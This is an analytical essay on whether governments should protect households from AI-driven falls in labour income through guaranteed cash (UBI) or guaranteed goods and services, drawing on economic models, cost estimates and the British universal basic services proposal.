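# Guaranteed Goods or Guaranteed Income: Protecting Material Needs When AI Lowers the Value of Labour

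## What falling labour value does to households, and the two kinds of guarantee

Governments can protect people from a fall in the value of their work in two broad ways. They can guarantee an income and let people buy what they need, or they can guarantee goods such as food, housing, heat and light, supplied directly or through vouchers that can be spent only on them. Both ideas are old. State pensions guarantee income, while public housing and wartime food rations guarantee goods. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument over which works better, because it could push down the wages that most people now use to pay for these goods.

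### Why so much depends on wages

Most people own little that earns money, so they sell their labour. In the United States, labour income makes up most of the average household's income in every fifth of the income distribution, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Income from capital, such as dividends and gains on selling shares, matters much more among the top 1%.

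Wages also support pensioners and unemployed people through social insurance. Programmes such as Social Security pensions and ordinary unemployment benefits typically run on compulsory contributions from workers or employers, and people qualify by having contributed. A long decline in wages would therefore affect pensioners too, unless the government found the money elsewhere.

Housing and food make up 47% of the average American household's spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) puts the yearly total at $81,905, including $27,790 for housing (of which $4,931 is for utilities and fuels) and $10,633 for food. Housing and food together cost slightly more than the $37,935 that the average household in the poorest fifth spends on everything. Households in that fifth report an average pre-tax income of only $18,125. Savings, loans and income that the survey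 misses presumably cover the difference, but these households have little room to absorb a lost wage.

When national income moves from wages to profits, most households get back very little of what they lose, because they own so little capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of households by wealth held 1.1% of those assets in early 2026. A companion Federal Reserve series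 puts the share of the next 40% at 11.6%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

### Three ways automation could go

An employer pays a person to do a task only while no machine can do it as well for less. Once AI can do a whole job, Growiec and colleagues expect the wage for that job to fall to the marginal cost of having AI do it. Money that used to go to workers then goes to the owners of the machines, so the labour share (the part of national income that workers receive) falls. How far it falls depends on whether people are still needed for any essential task.

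Their framework makes this precise. Output comes from physical capital (buildings and equipment, but also computer chips and robots) combined with cognitive work. Cognitive work, $S$, comes from people, $H$, and from AI. One formula they use for it is

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work and $\omega$ measures how easily AI can replace people. The work needs both people and AI when $\omega$ is below zero, but AI can do all of it alone when $\omega$ is above zero.

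The sign of $\omega$ determines whether more AI makes workers richer or poorer relative to AI owners. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is one half and that the economy has nine units of AI input for every unit of human input. With $\omega = -1$, people are the scarce input and receive 90% of the income from cognitive work. With $\omega = 1$, they receive 10%. If the ratio rises to ninety-nine to one, these shares become 99% and 1%.

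Growiec and colleagues consider three scenarios. In the mildest, AI remains a tool that people use. Inequality rises for a while because few people own AI, then gradually falls back towards its earlier level as human work becomes the bottleneck. Labour keeps a stable share of income.

Under partial automation, AI performs some essential tasks entirely on its own but cannot perform others. Workers move into the tasks that still need them, where they are scarce and well paid. Labour's share again settles at a stable level in the long run. Before then, output rises much further, and the period in which AI owners take an unusually large share may last longer.

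Under full automation, by contrast, AI can perform every essential task, so production no longer needs people and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Companies can copy AI software onto whatever hardware they have, so software becomes abundant and cheap and earns little of the income. Chips and robots stay scarce, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, and the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of that capital.

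Some workers can lose their income even if the labour share stays stable, because the share is a total across all workers. Raises for electricians could offset translators' losses in that total without helping the translators. Growiec and colleagues expect that people whose jobs contain essential tasks that resist automation will probably earn significantly more, while people in fully automatable jobs will earn what the machine costs. So partial automation is already a reason to want some guarantee, even if many people would need it only for a few years.

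Under full automation, labour's share of income can fall towards zero while wages hold steady, if the economy grows fast enough. Whether those wages still cover rent depends on prices, and the framework can't be used to determine that. It is deliberately vague about market power and people's preferences, and it gives no dates or quantities for any of its scenarios.

### What has happened, and what economists only forecast

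The American labour share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

Generative AI can't explain most of this decline, which happened before it existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest fall also largely predate the AI boom, and come from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He saw no reason for the decline to stop at 50%. The pattern extends beyond the United States. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports International Labour Organization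 (ILO) figures showing that output per hour rose 58% worldwide between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose 53%.

Employment has held up better than labour's share of income. The ILO expected global unemployment to stay at around 4.9% in 2026, or some 186 million people (Lennon, 2026). *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI in payroll records covering millions of American workers.

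They did find that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to assist with their work.

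It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not causal estimates. The gap remains when they drop technology firms and adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. Their payroll sample also shows larger gaps than national surveys do. The 19% is a relative figure. Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% from November 2022 while employment in the comparison group grew by about 10%, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. That is rather early for AI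 to be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT came out only that November.

Employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, with little sign so far of dismissals or lower base pay. This matters for the design of any guarantee, whatever the cause turns out to be, because unemployment insurance that depends on past contributions does little for someone who was never hired.

Forecast effects are much larger than those recorded so far. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models three paths to 2030. Axios summarised the results in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the modest case, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and unemployment hardly changes. In the substantial case, AI does 12%, GDP is 8.3% larger than it would have been without AI, and unemployment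 reaches 4.6%. In the extreme case, AI does nearly a third of all work, GDP is 32% larger, and unemployment is nearly 12%.

In the extreme case, which is the most relevant to guarantees, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45.2% (the starting point shows that Korinek and colleagues measure it differently from the official American series). Total labour income ends about half a percent higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income ends 81.4% higher. An economy can therefore grow by a third, well short of full automation, while workers as a group gain almost nothing. With nearly one worker in eight unemployed, many households would do much worse than the average. None of this has happened, and the modellers do not claim that it must.

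### Money, goods and the schemes in between

A cash guarantee is a secure entitlement to money. The best-known form is universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every person with no means test and no work requirement. An in-kind guarantee is a secure entitlement to particular goods or services. Its broadest form is universal basic services (UBS), under which the state supplies essentials such as housing, food, transport and internet access free or nearly free. A one-off cheque or a food parcel that depends on somebody's goodwill is not secure, so it does not count as a guarantee.

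Most real schemes sit somewhere between a pure payment and a pure delivery of goods.

| Scheme | What the household gets | What it can still choose | Who pays when prices rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Regular money, no conditions | Everything | The household, unless the payment rises too |
| Restricted payment card | Money that cannot buy certain things | Anything off the banned list | The household, unless the payment rises too |
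| Food voucher | A sum for food only | Which food, and usually which shop | The household, unless the voucher's value rises |
| Rent subsidy | Help with the rent on a private home | Which home, if the landlord agrees | The tenant if the subsidy is a flat sum; mostly the government if it covers whatever rent exceeds a set share of income |
| Free energy allowance | A fixed quantity of power or fuel | How to use it | The government or supplier up to the limit, the household beyond it |
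| Public home | A dwelling at low or no rent | Often little about size or location | The public landlord, if the rent stays fixed |

The last two columns vary independently. A food voucher is an in-kind guarantee because it limits what people can buy, but if it is for a fixed sum, it loses value in a food-price spike just as cash does. A cash payment that rose automatically with local rents would protect tenants from rent increases without restricting what anyone could buy. Whether the state should steer people's spending is therefore a separate question from who should bear the risk of rising prices, though the two are often confused.

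Countries already combine cash and in-kind support. The United States gives poor households cash (Supplemental Security Income), food benefits, housing assistance and help with energy bills. Much of the growth in American support has been in kind. The Congressional Budget Office calculates that public health insurance from Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program rose from 9% of the poorest fifth of households' income before transfers and taxes in 1979 to 48% in 2022.

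How a government raises the money is separate from what it provides. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with state-owned investment funds. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its fund, while Norway spends its fund's returns on public services. A third approach, universal basic capital (UBC), gives people income-earning assets instead of a payment.

### Two kinds of bargaining power

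Paid work gives people leverage as well as income. An employer who needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, and a government whose economy depends on those workers has reason to keep them reasonably content. A guarantee might replace the income without replacing either form of leverage.

Workers' bargaining power over employers comes from being able to refuse work. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a person can fall back on if a deal fails. Someone whose food and rent are secure for the next six months can turn down a job that someone with no food at home has to take. In principle, either money or goods can provide this outside option.

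People have bargaining power over governments and the owners of AI when they are needed or feared. They are needed when their labour and taxes keep the country going, and feared when they can vote a government out, riot, or stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that a UBI would last only as long as those in charge chose to keep paying it. On this view, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution perhaps partly because industry needed educated people and gathered them in cities, where they could organise. If robots did all the work, strikes would no longer stop production.

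They also reply that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour employers do not much value, above all the elderly. This is evidence that people can keep receiving support after their labour loses its value. It is weaker evidence for a world in which almost nobody's labour is valuable, because today's pensioners are supported by taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves.

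People can have one of these kinds of power without the other. A generous UBI might let a cleaner quit working for a bad boss but leave her entirely dependent on the ministry that pays it. Under full automation, the freedom to refuse work gives people no leverage, because no employer wants their labour. Their power over governments and AI companies then matters far more.

Four questions, then, apply to any guarantee, whether it comes as money or as goods:

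- Does it deliver the goods? A rent payment houses people only if there are homes to rent at that price, and a right to a home houses them only if somebody builds it.
- Does it last? Prices rise and governments change. A benefit that nobody uprates shrinks without anyone having to vote against it.
- Who can capture it? A landlord can raise the rent when tenants' benefits go up, and an official can sell places on a housing list.
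- What power does it leave people? The answer for a worker facing an employer may differ from the answer for a citizen facing the state, or facing the company that owns the machines.

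## The case for a guaranteed income

Advocates of basic income often start from freedom and treat poverty relief as one consequence of it. Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher best known for defending basic income, separates formal freedom from real freedom. A cleaner is formally free to retrain as a nurse because no law stops her, but she is really free to do it only if she can also pay her rent during the course. The Citizen's Income Trust summarises his view as being that the most just society is the one that gives the most real freedom to whoever has the least.

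The state should therefore pay in money and without conditions, since free goods, vouchers and conditions all rule out some of the things a person might want to do. The payment should be as high as the economy can sustain. Taxes that shrank the economy too far would also shrink the payment, so Van Parijs can defend capitalism, provided its productivity funds the highest sustainable basic income.

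In *Justifying Basic Income*, Ian Gough (1996) noted that Van Parijs's proposal closely resembles a right that he and Len Doyal had defended, everyone's right to the best level of need satisfaction a society can sustain. He thought the likeness superficial because the ethical goals are so different. Van Parijs wants people to be able to do whatever they want, while a theory of needs starts from what everyone must have.

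In his 2019 essay *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*, the economist Guy Standing argues that people owe most of their income to the work of earlier generations, so a society that lets individuals inherit private wealth should let everyone inherit a share of the common wealth. He would fund equal dividends with levies on commercial use of the commons, in which he includes land, water, air and inherited ideas. Standing says this case holds whether or not machines take people's jobs. It applies rather well to AI companies, though, because they train their models on other people's writing.

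The classic objection is that a guaranteed income would make people idle. Elsa Fornero, a former Italian labour minister, said in 2012 that with a basic income Italians would lie about in the sun and eat pasta. An interviewer put her remark to Van Parijs in il manifesto's *Philippe Van Parijs*. Part of the objection is a prediction, which trials can test. The rest is a complaint that it is unfair for people who work to support people who could work but don't. Standing's argument offers an answer, since nobody expects an heir to work for a legacy. The complaint also assumes that work is available, so it weakens if AI takes the work away.

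### Why money and not goods

Standing makes the practical case by imagining what advocates of each policy would say. The advocate of basic income says "I do not know what you need" and gives people the means to get it, while the advocate of universal services claims to know what they need.

Free bus travel, for example, helps people who live on a bus route and want to go where the bus goes. It does nothing for a village without buses or for someone who commutes by train. The best evidence Standing offers comes from German social care, where people can choose between services and a cash payment worth less than the services. Three-quarters take the cash, because it lets relatives or friends look after them at home. (This is not quite proof that they know best. Some families may need the money, and the relative who fills in the form isn't always the person who needs the care.)

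A guaranteed income also lets people save, move and pool their resources. A family can save several months' payments for a new boiler, which it can't do with unused bus rides. It can keep its income if it moves to a cheaper town, whereas public housing may tie it to one address. Two adults who share a home can put both their payments towards one rent.

People would not have to prove need to receive a guaranteed income. Standing criticises a British proposal for universal basic services, costed at £42 billion or 2.3% of GDP, that would have given free meals to 2.2 million households judged short of food. Someone would have to decide which households qualified, and Standing expects that many eligible people would miss out and that others would stay away from shame, as he says happens with American food stamps. Those who did qualify would lose the meals once they earned more, which would deepen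 the existing poverty trap. Citing Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Standing puts that trap at 80% for claimants who move into the kind of low-paid job they could get.

Complaints about officials' power over the poor are much older than the welfare state. In *Security and Laissez Faire*, Emma Rothschild recalls Adam Smith's objection that the English Poor Laws left the poor subject to "the caprice of any churchwarden or overseer". She considers such arguments good reasons to take a universal payment seriously.

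But these objections apply only to rationed goods. People can borrow a library book, for example, without proving need. Will Stronge also notes that several items in the British proposal, including housing, were not really universal, and he regrets that people treat income and services as alternatives.

A flat payment needs few officials. The government must keep a register of residents and find a way to pay people who have no bank account, but it does not have to check anyone's earnings, savings or living arrangements. Some people's needs cost more to meet, so an equal payment leaves a wheelchair user who needs an adapted flat worse off than a neighbour who does not. Standing would add supplements for disability and frailty, but assessing people for them would reduce the administrative saving.

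### Who now proposes cash because of AI

AI executives and ministers have turned to basic income because of the threat to jobs, a reason Standing sets aside. Their proposals are more conditional than they appear in headlines.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, calls on governments to track job losses better and to slow them with measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI still causes large job losses and permanently lowers the demand for labour, he thinks a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He names UBI as one way to provide it and suggests funding it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but he does not specify an amount or a tax rate. He also mentions universal capital accounts, a form of UBC.

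Anthropic's own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more cautious still. At 10% unemployment, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with some relief for basic needs. It lists basic income only for "unprecedented" unemployment, as one option alongside sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing schemes. Even the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, with unemployment of nearly 12%, is closer to the 10% tier. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends.

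*Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expects work to become optional within a couple of decades and wants a "universal high income", but has said little about how it would operate. Musk has also said that there will be no poverty and so no need to save, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). This forecast of abundance doesn't specify what people would be entitled to, or from whom.

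Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to pay for American cash trials. But Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* Altman said fixed payments would not be enough by themselves, and that he now favours giving people a stake in AI.

Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that workers in declining industries would need "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong retraining. He had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for it.

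Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on work. By October he had dropped the term as too loaded, though he still wanted to look closely at the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also wanted to tax AI revenue, but to pay for retraining and rebuilding the labour market rather than a basic income. In November Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had hinted at sympathy for a basic income. These remarks show that the idea has reached governments, including a conservative one, but they are far from a bill that sets an amount.

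Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that one reason to choose unconditional cash is that it would reach the young people whom unemployment insurance misses. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide whether AI had caused a person's unemployment.

### What it would cost

A payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. Aran Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that this is roughly 11% of GDP, which was $29.35 trillion in late 2024. The total implies 258 million adults. There are now closer to 270 million, which adds about $140 billion, but GDP has grown too, so 11% is still a fair round figure.

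It would not buy a comfortable life. A couple would receive $24,000 a year, less than the average American household spends on housing alone.

The gross cost overstates how much money is redistributed, because most people who receive the payment also pay tax towards it. Suppose five adults each get $12,000, and their other income, which totals $300,000, is taxed at an extra 20%. The tax raises $60,000, which covers all five payments.

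| Other income | UBI | Extra tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | +$10,000 |
| $25,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
| $45,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| $70,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | −$2,000 |
| $150,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

The government sends out $60,000, but only $20,000 moves from richer people to poorer ones. If the American bill shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 11% of GDP to a little under 4%, or about $1 trillion. The actual proportion depends on how the government designs the tax and how unequal incomes are. Savings on any benefits that the UBI replaced would reduce the cost further.

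Standing accuses advocates of services of unfairly comparing the net cost of services with the gross cost of a basic income. They reduce their estimate of the cost of free childcare from £33 billion to £1.7 billion by counting extra tax receipts and lower benefit spending. He is right that the comparison is unfair, but the gross cost of a basic income still matters because it determines the tax rate. In the example, everybody, including the person on $10,000, keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn.

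The example also assumes that most people have wages to tax. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, the government will have to raise more of the money from capital.

### Could AI profits pay for it?

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become for its profits to fund the 11% payment without new taxes or new jobs. In his model, machines do a fixed 42% of the economy's tasks, and no new tasks appear. AI multiplies the productivity of the automated tasks by a factor $\gamma$, which equals 1 for pre-AI machinery. The tasks complement one another, so as automated output gets cheaper, spending shifts towards the work that people still do. Households save a constant 22% of output.

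The government receives a share $\Theta$ of the income from capital, and running costs use up a fraction $c$ of what it receives. If $B/Y$ is the cost of the UBI as a share of GDP, and $R(\gamma)$ is capital's share of national income, the payment is affordable when

$$\Theta\,(1-c)\,R(\gamma) \ge \frac{B}{Y}$$

Capital's share rises with AI's productivity, according to $R(\gamma) = R(1)\,\gamma^{1/\sigma}$. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Nayebi sets it at 0.66. Solving for $\gamma$ gives the threshold:

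$$\gamma^{*} = \left(\frac{B/Y}{\Theta\,(1-c)\,R(1)}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Nayebi sets $\Theta$ at 14.5%, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporations, and $c$ at 60%, because one estimate puts OpenAI's gross margin at about 40%. His other settings make $R(1)$ about 0.14. The bracket is then about 13.5 and the threshold about 5.6, which gives his headline figure of five to six times the productivity of earlier automation. AI would pass that level around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, around 2038 if it doubled every five years, and around 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

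However, these settings cannot produce that result. A government that receives 14.5% of capital income and loses 60% of it to costs keeps 5.8% of capital income. Even if all national income went to capital, this would pay for a UBI of only 5.8% of GDP. To reach 11%, capital income would have to be about 190% of GDP. The formula allows this because it puts no ceiling on $R(\gamma)$, which passes 100% when $\gamma$ is only about 3.6.

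Nayebi calculates that raising the public share to one third would lower the threshold to about three. The government would then keep 13.3% of capital income, and the UBI would be affordable once capital took about 82% of national income. That would be a very automated economy, since labour still receives 45.2% even in the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues. In that scenario, at Nayebi's running costs, the government would need to take about half of all capital income to fund the UBI. His 60% figure for running costs may be too high, since corporation tax already falls on profits after costs. With no further deduction, a 14.5% share would be enough once capital took 76% of national income. But existing corporate tax revenue pays for other things, so the government would still have to replace that revenue or cut spending.

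In the model, monopoly also makes a UBI easier to fund. A single AI supplier makes larger profits than several competing ones, so the threshold is lower when one company dominates and rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to about five. A government that relied on those profits to fund a UBI would have a reason to tolerate the monopoly.

### Would people waste the money?

Recent trials suggest that most recipients do not waste the money. In 2020, OpenResearch, which Altman helped to finance, began a series of American experiments that gave regular payments to mostly low-income people. Rogelberg reports that recipients spent more on basic needs and on other people. Marinescu adds that many poor recipients can raise their spending only modestly because they are in debt. Repaying debt is hardly a waste, though it doesn't help them buy food that month.

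These results may not fully carry over to a permanent payment for everyone. *The return of universalism to social policy* (Malik, 2019) cites a study for the union federation Public Services International which found that most basic income trials had targeted low-income groups. So the evidence is best for people who are short of necessities, whom a guarantee most needs to protect. There is much less evidence about what a middle-class household would do with the money. A rise in average spending on basics also doesn't show that every recipient eats properly, and someone who cares most about those who don't may still prefer a food voucher.

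Standing warns that providing free food on a large scale would risk waste, and claims that people take less care of things they get for nothing.

### Would a UBI replace public services?

Some supporters of a universal basic income (UBI) hope it will replace existing welfare programmes. Malik describes a right-wing version that would do this while giving citizens a bare minimum and shrinking the state. This version could leave poor people worse off. Poor American households already get much of their support as public health insurance, so if a UBI replaced it, they would have to buy private insurance before spending any of the money on food or rent.

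Standing wants more and better public services alongside a basic income, and denies that the two conflict. Writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, Matu Mureithi likewise says in *AI, the Future of Work* (2026) that basic income is no substitute for good public services. One common design keeps existing benefits as top-ups and reduces them by the amount of the basic income, so that nobody who depends on them loses money. Standing also points out that Britain lost more than 3,000 bus routes in a decade, which shows that governments can cut services even without a basic income.

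These are good reasons to think that a UBI need not replace services, but advocates won't decide how it is funded. A finance minister who has to find 11% of GDP and doesn't want to raise taxes by that much will look for money in existing spending. The risk to services therefore depends mostly on where the money comes from, which the AI-era proposals have so far left vague.

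## The case for guaranteed goods and services

Advocates of guaranteed services start from what people need, so somebody has to decide what those needs are, a problem that advocates of cash don't have. In *The Case for Universal Basic Services*, Gough (2020) accepts that services can be criticised for overriding people's choices, and answers this criticism with the theory of need he developed with Len Doyal.

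### Needs, and who defines them

Doyal and Gough argue that all people need health, autonomy and the chance to take part in their society, because anyone who goes without them suffers serious harm. By autonomy they mean the ability to reflect critically on one's own situation. To meet these basic needs, people require more specific things, including water, food, shelter, education, healthcare and close relationships.

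Unlike wants, needs have limits, since a person can have enough food or heat. One need also cannot stand in for another, as extra schooling does not feed someone who is hungry. A single money total hides whether each need is met, because one household may have a dry home while another with the same income does not. Gough therefore wants everyone to have enough of each essential.

How much is enough, and what form it should take, varies from place to place. Gough warns against letting officials, academics or politicians decide this alone. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public hears from experts and then draws up recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 led to the referendum that legalised abortion.

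An assembly could plausibly settle what a decent home must contain. It is a weaker answer to Standing's objection to other people deciding what a particular person needs, because a vegetarian who lost the vote would still have her food chosen by someone else.

### What the advocates would provide

In *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020), Anna Coote and Andrew Percy want to improve free healthcare and education, and to provide social care, childcare, housing, transport and internet access in the same way, to whoever needs them, regardless of ability to pay.

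The state would guarantee access without running every service itself. *Universal Basic Services* (Coote, 2023) proposes letting councils, co-operatives, charities and companies supply services under licences that set rules on access, quality and staff pay. Norway already does something like this for childcare. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The case for a Social Guarantee*, every child there has a legal right to a place, and parents pay low fees that depend on their income.

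The proposals differ most over food. Coote expects people to keep buying most of their own, while the state mainly regulates safety, advertising and production. Jones, Mullally and Siravo (2025), in *Universal Basic Services*, a report for the British think tank Autonomy, want a Public Food Service that offers everyone free meals, shared pantries and community dining. They would also build public housing on a massive scale, take existing homes off the market, and make local transport and broadband free. They also count galleries and public outdoor pools as essentials.

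### Why supply them collectively

Collective supply can be cheaper. One set of water pipes costs less than two, and a private company that owns the only set can overcharge unless somebody regulates it. A public supplier doesn't have to advertise or pay dividends. In medicine, patients often can't tell whether they need the operation a doctor recommends, so a doctor who profits from operating may operate too often.

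Coote, Kasliwal and Percy (2019), in their literature review *Universal Basic Services*, admit that definitive studies of public-sector efficiency are rare and mostly concern healthcare. They cite official figures showing that the mainly market-based American system spent £6,311 per person and the British system £2,777, yet average life expectancy was 78.8 years in the United States and 81.4 in Britain. Life expectancy depends on much besides medicine, but the gap in spending is hard to dismiss. There is much less reason to expect the state to supply food more cheaply, because shops compete and shoppers can judge its quality for themselves.

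Some needs also vary widely from person to person. Most people never need years of residential care, and those who do could not pay for it out of a modest basic income. A free service works as insurance against such costs. Childcare needs also vary, though they are more predictable. Coote cites British research in which free childcare cut the annual income needed for a minimum standard of living by more than £7,500 for a lone parent with one small child, and by more than £13,000 for a couple with two.

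Free services also narrow the gap between rich and poor. Gough cites a study of 27 developed countries in which public services were worth 76% of the disposable income of the poorest fifth and 14% of that of the richest fifth. But the percentages would be roughly the same if every fifth received services of equal value, so an equal cash payment costing the same in total would narrow the gap by about as much. Most of the value came from health and education. Social housing accounted for less than two of the 76 percentage points, so the study is poor evidence about free homes.

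Coote and colleagues expect shared services to build solidarity, by which they mean sympathy and a sense of responsibility between people who may be strangers. Services give people experience of depending on one another, can bring different social groups together, and reduce the inequality that keeps those groups apart. Some critics predict instead that state help will weaken the help people get from relatives and neighbours. The Nordic countries have more universal services and tend to have stronger social ties, which is evidence against this prediction. But the services may not have created those ties, because people who trust each other may be more willing to pay for services.

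The supply argument matters most for this debate. If a city is short of homes, giving every tenant more money lets them bid against each other for the same flats, whereas building council homes increases the supply. Olk, Schneider and Hickel make the related claim in *How universal public services can end the cost-of-living crisis* that public provision of basic needs can fight price shocks.

Making something free does not by itself produce more of it. Free travel on existing buses, for example, mostly makes them fuller. Gough estimates that free bus travel in Britain would cost about 0.26% of GDP, plus another 0.63% for capital investment.

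Coote adds that public services would create jobs, many of them in caring and teaching. She thinks these jobs depend on human relationships that AI cannot replace. If so, services could employ many of the people who lose other work, though their wage bills would rise relative to the price of automated goods. If AI can do these jobs, it could make the services cheaper but would replace those workers too.

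### The University College London plan

In *Social prosperity for the future*, a report for University College London, Portes, Reed and Percy (2017) introduced the term "universal basic services" and estimated the cost of the British version that Standing criticises. They proposed it partly as a response to automation. Portes expected driverless cars, drones and "intelligent" systems to threaten many jobs, while most of the gains went to company owners and people with scarce skills. The plan would reduce what people have to spend on essentials, and its designers thought this would also make low wages easier to live on.

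They did not rely on UBI, partly because of its cost. A payment of £73.10 a week to every citizen, equal to unemployment benefit at the time, would have cost nearly £250 billion a year, or 13% of GDP. The government would still have had to deal separately with disability and housing costs. Their four new services would cost 2.3% of GDP.

| Service | Yearly cost | Who would get it | Weekly value to a user | Same money shared among everyone, per person per week |
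|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million rent-free homes, plus help with bills | £13.0bn | Households in need | £86.87 | £3.85 |
| 1.8 billion meals | £4.0bn | 2.2 million households short of food | £12.96 | £1.19 |
| Free local buses | £5.2bn | Anyone who uses them | £21.20 | £1.54 |
| Phone, internet and TV licence | £19.9bn | Everyone | £5.43 | £5.88 |
| All four | £42.16bn | | £126.46 | £12.47 |

The housing figure depends heavily on cheap borrowing. At £189,000 each, the homes would cost £283.5 billion to build. Portes and colleagues assume that the government borrows this over 30 years at 1.8% interest and so repays £12.3 billion a year. At 5%, it would repay £18.4 billion. They add £4.9 billion for the council tax and utility bills of both the new tenants and 1.2 million existing council tenants. They then subtract £4.2 billion that the government would save on housing benefit, and include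 nothing for repairs.

### Testing the comparison with cash

In the bottom row of the table, the figure for services is about ten times the figure for cash, mostly because the two cover different groups of people. The £126.46 is the gain to someone who gets a free home, free meals, free buses and free internet all at once, while the £12.47 comes from dividing the money among 65 million people. Portes and colleagues attribute the difference to services saving their users more than they cost to provide. Phone and internet access is the only one of the four services that practically everyone would use, and it is worth slightly less than the equivalent cash.

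Portes and colleagues put the average gain for a household in the poorest tenth at £83.23 a week, although the four figures behind that total add up to only £72.23. Taxpayers in the upper six tenths would gain £20.21 on average and pay £40.63 in extra tax. If the £42.16 billion were instead paid in cash and divided equally among Britain's roughly 27.5 million households, each would get about £29 a week. Even using the lower total, the services are worth about two and a half times as much as the cash to a household in the poorest tenth.

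The comparison is still unfair because the homes and meals go only to people in need, while the cash goes to everyone. A fair test would give the same money to the same households. The housing budget would then provide £93 a week for each of the 2.7 million tenant households that the plan helps. The designers value the housing service at £87 a week for new tenants and £35 for existing tenants, who get help with bills but no free rent. The food budget would provide £35 a week for each household short of food, and the meals are worth about £31. On these figures, targeted cash does at least as well as the services, and the plan's large advantage over UBI comes from its targeting.

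But these figures probably undervalue services. Portes and colleagues priced meals and broadband at about what households would pay for them anyway, so they counted none of the savings expected from collective supply. They valued free rent at £52 a week, based on existing social rents, though private rents are usually higher. The public would also own 1.5 million more homes once it had repaid the loan, an asset that cash payments to tenants would not create.

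Free buses also reach bus users without anyone having to prove need. Fewer than one in five working-age households spend anything on buses, and the tax office doesn't know which ones do.

### Are these services universal?

Anthony Painter, who reviewed the plan for the Royal Society of Arts, called it "targeted living cost support". He calculated that its value falls from £126 to £39 a week without the free home. It falls to £18 for someone who also doesn't use public transport, and to £5 if they don't get the meals either. These figures slightly overstate the plan's value, because 92% of households would not qualify for the meals and could gain at most about £27 without a free home. Like Standing, Painter expected the free food to carry a stigma.

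Coote and colleagues answer the charge that such services aren't universal by defining a universal service as one that everybody is entitled to when they need it. Britain's National Health Service is considered universal even though healthy people get no operations. The comparison works less well for the meals, because rich people fall ill but don't run short of food. The meals would therefore need the kind of test that Standing objects to.

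Jones (2025), in *From basic services to public luxury*, concedes that many of the 2017 services were not universal, and concludes that advocates should ask for more. He thinks the word "basic" sets too low a standard. He wants public services so good that everyone would choose them, and points to the British Restaurants of the Second World War, a network of subsidised public dining rooms, some of which had murals, pianos and fresh flowers.

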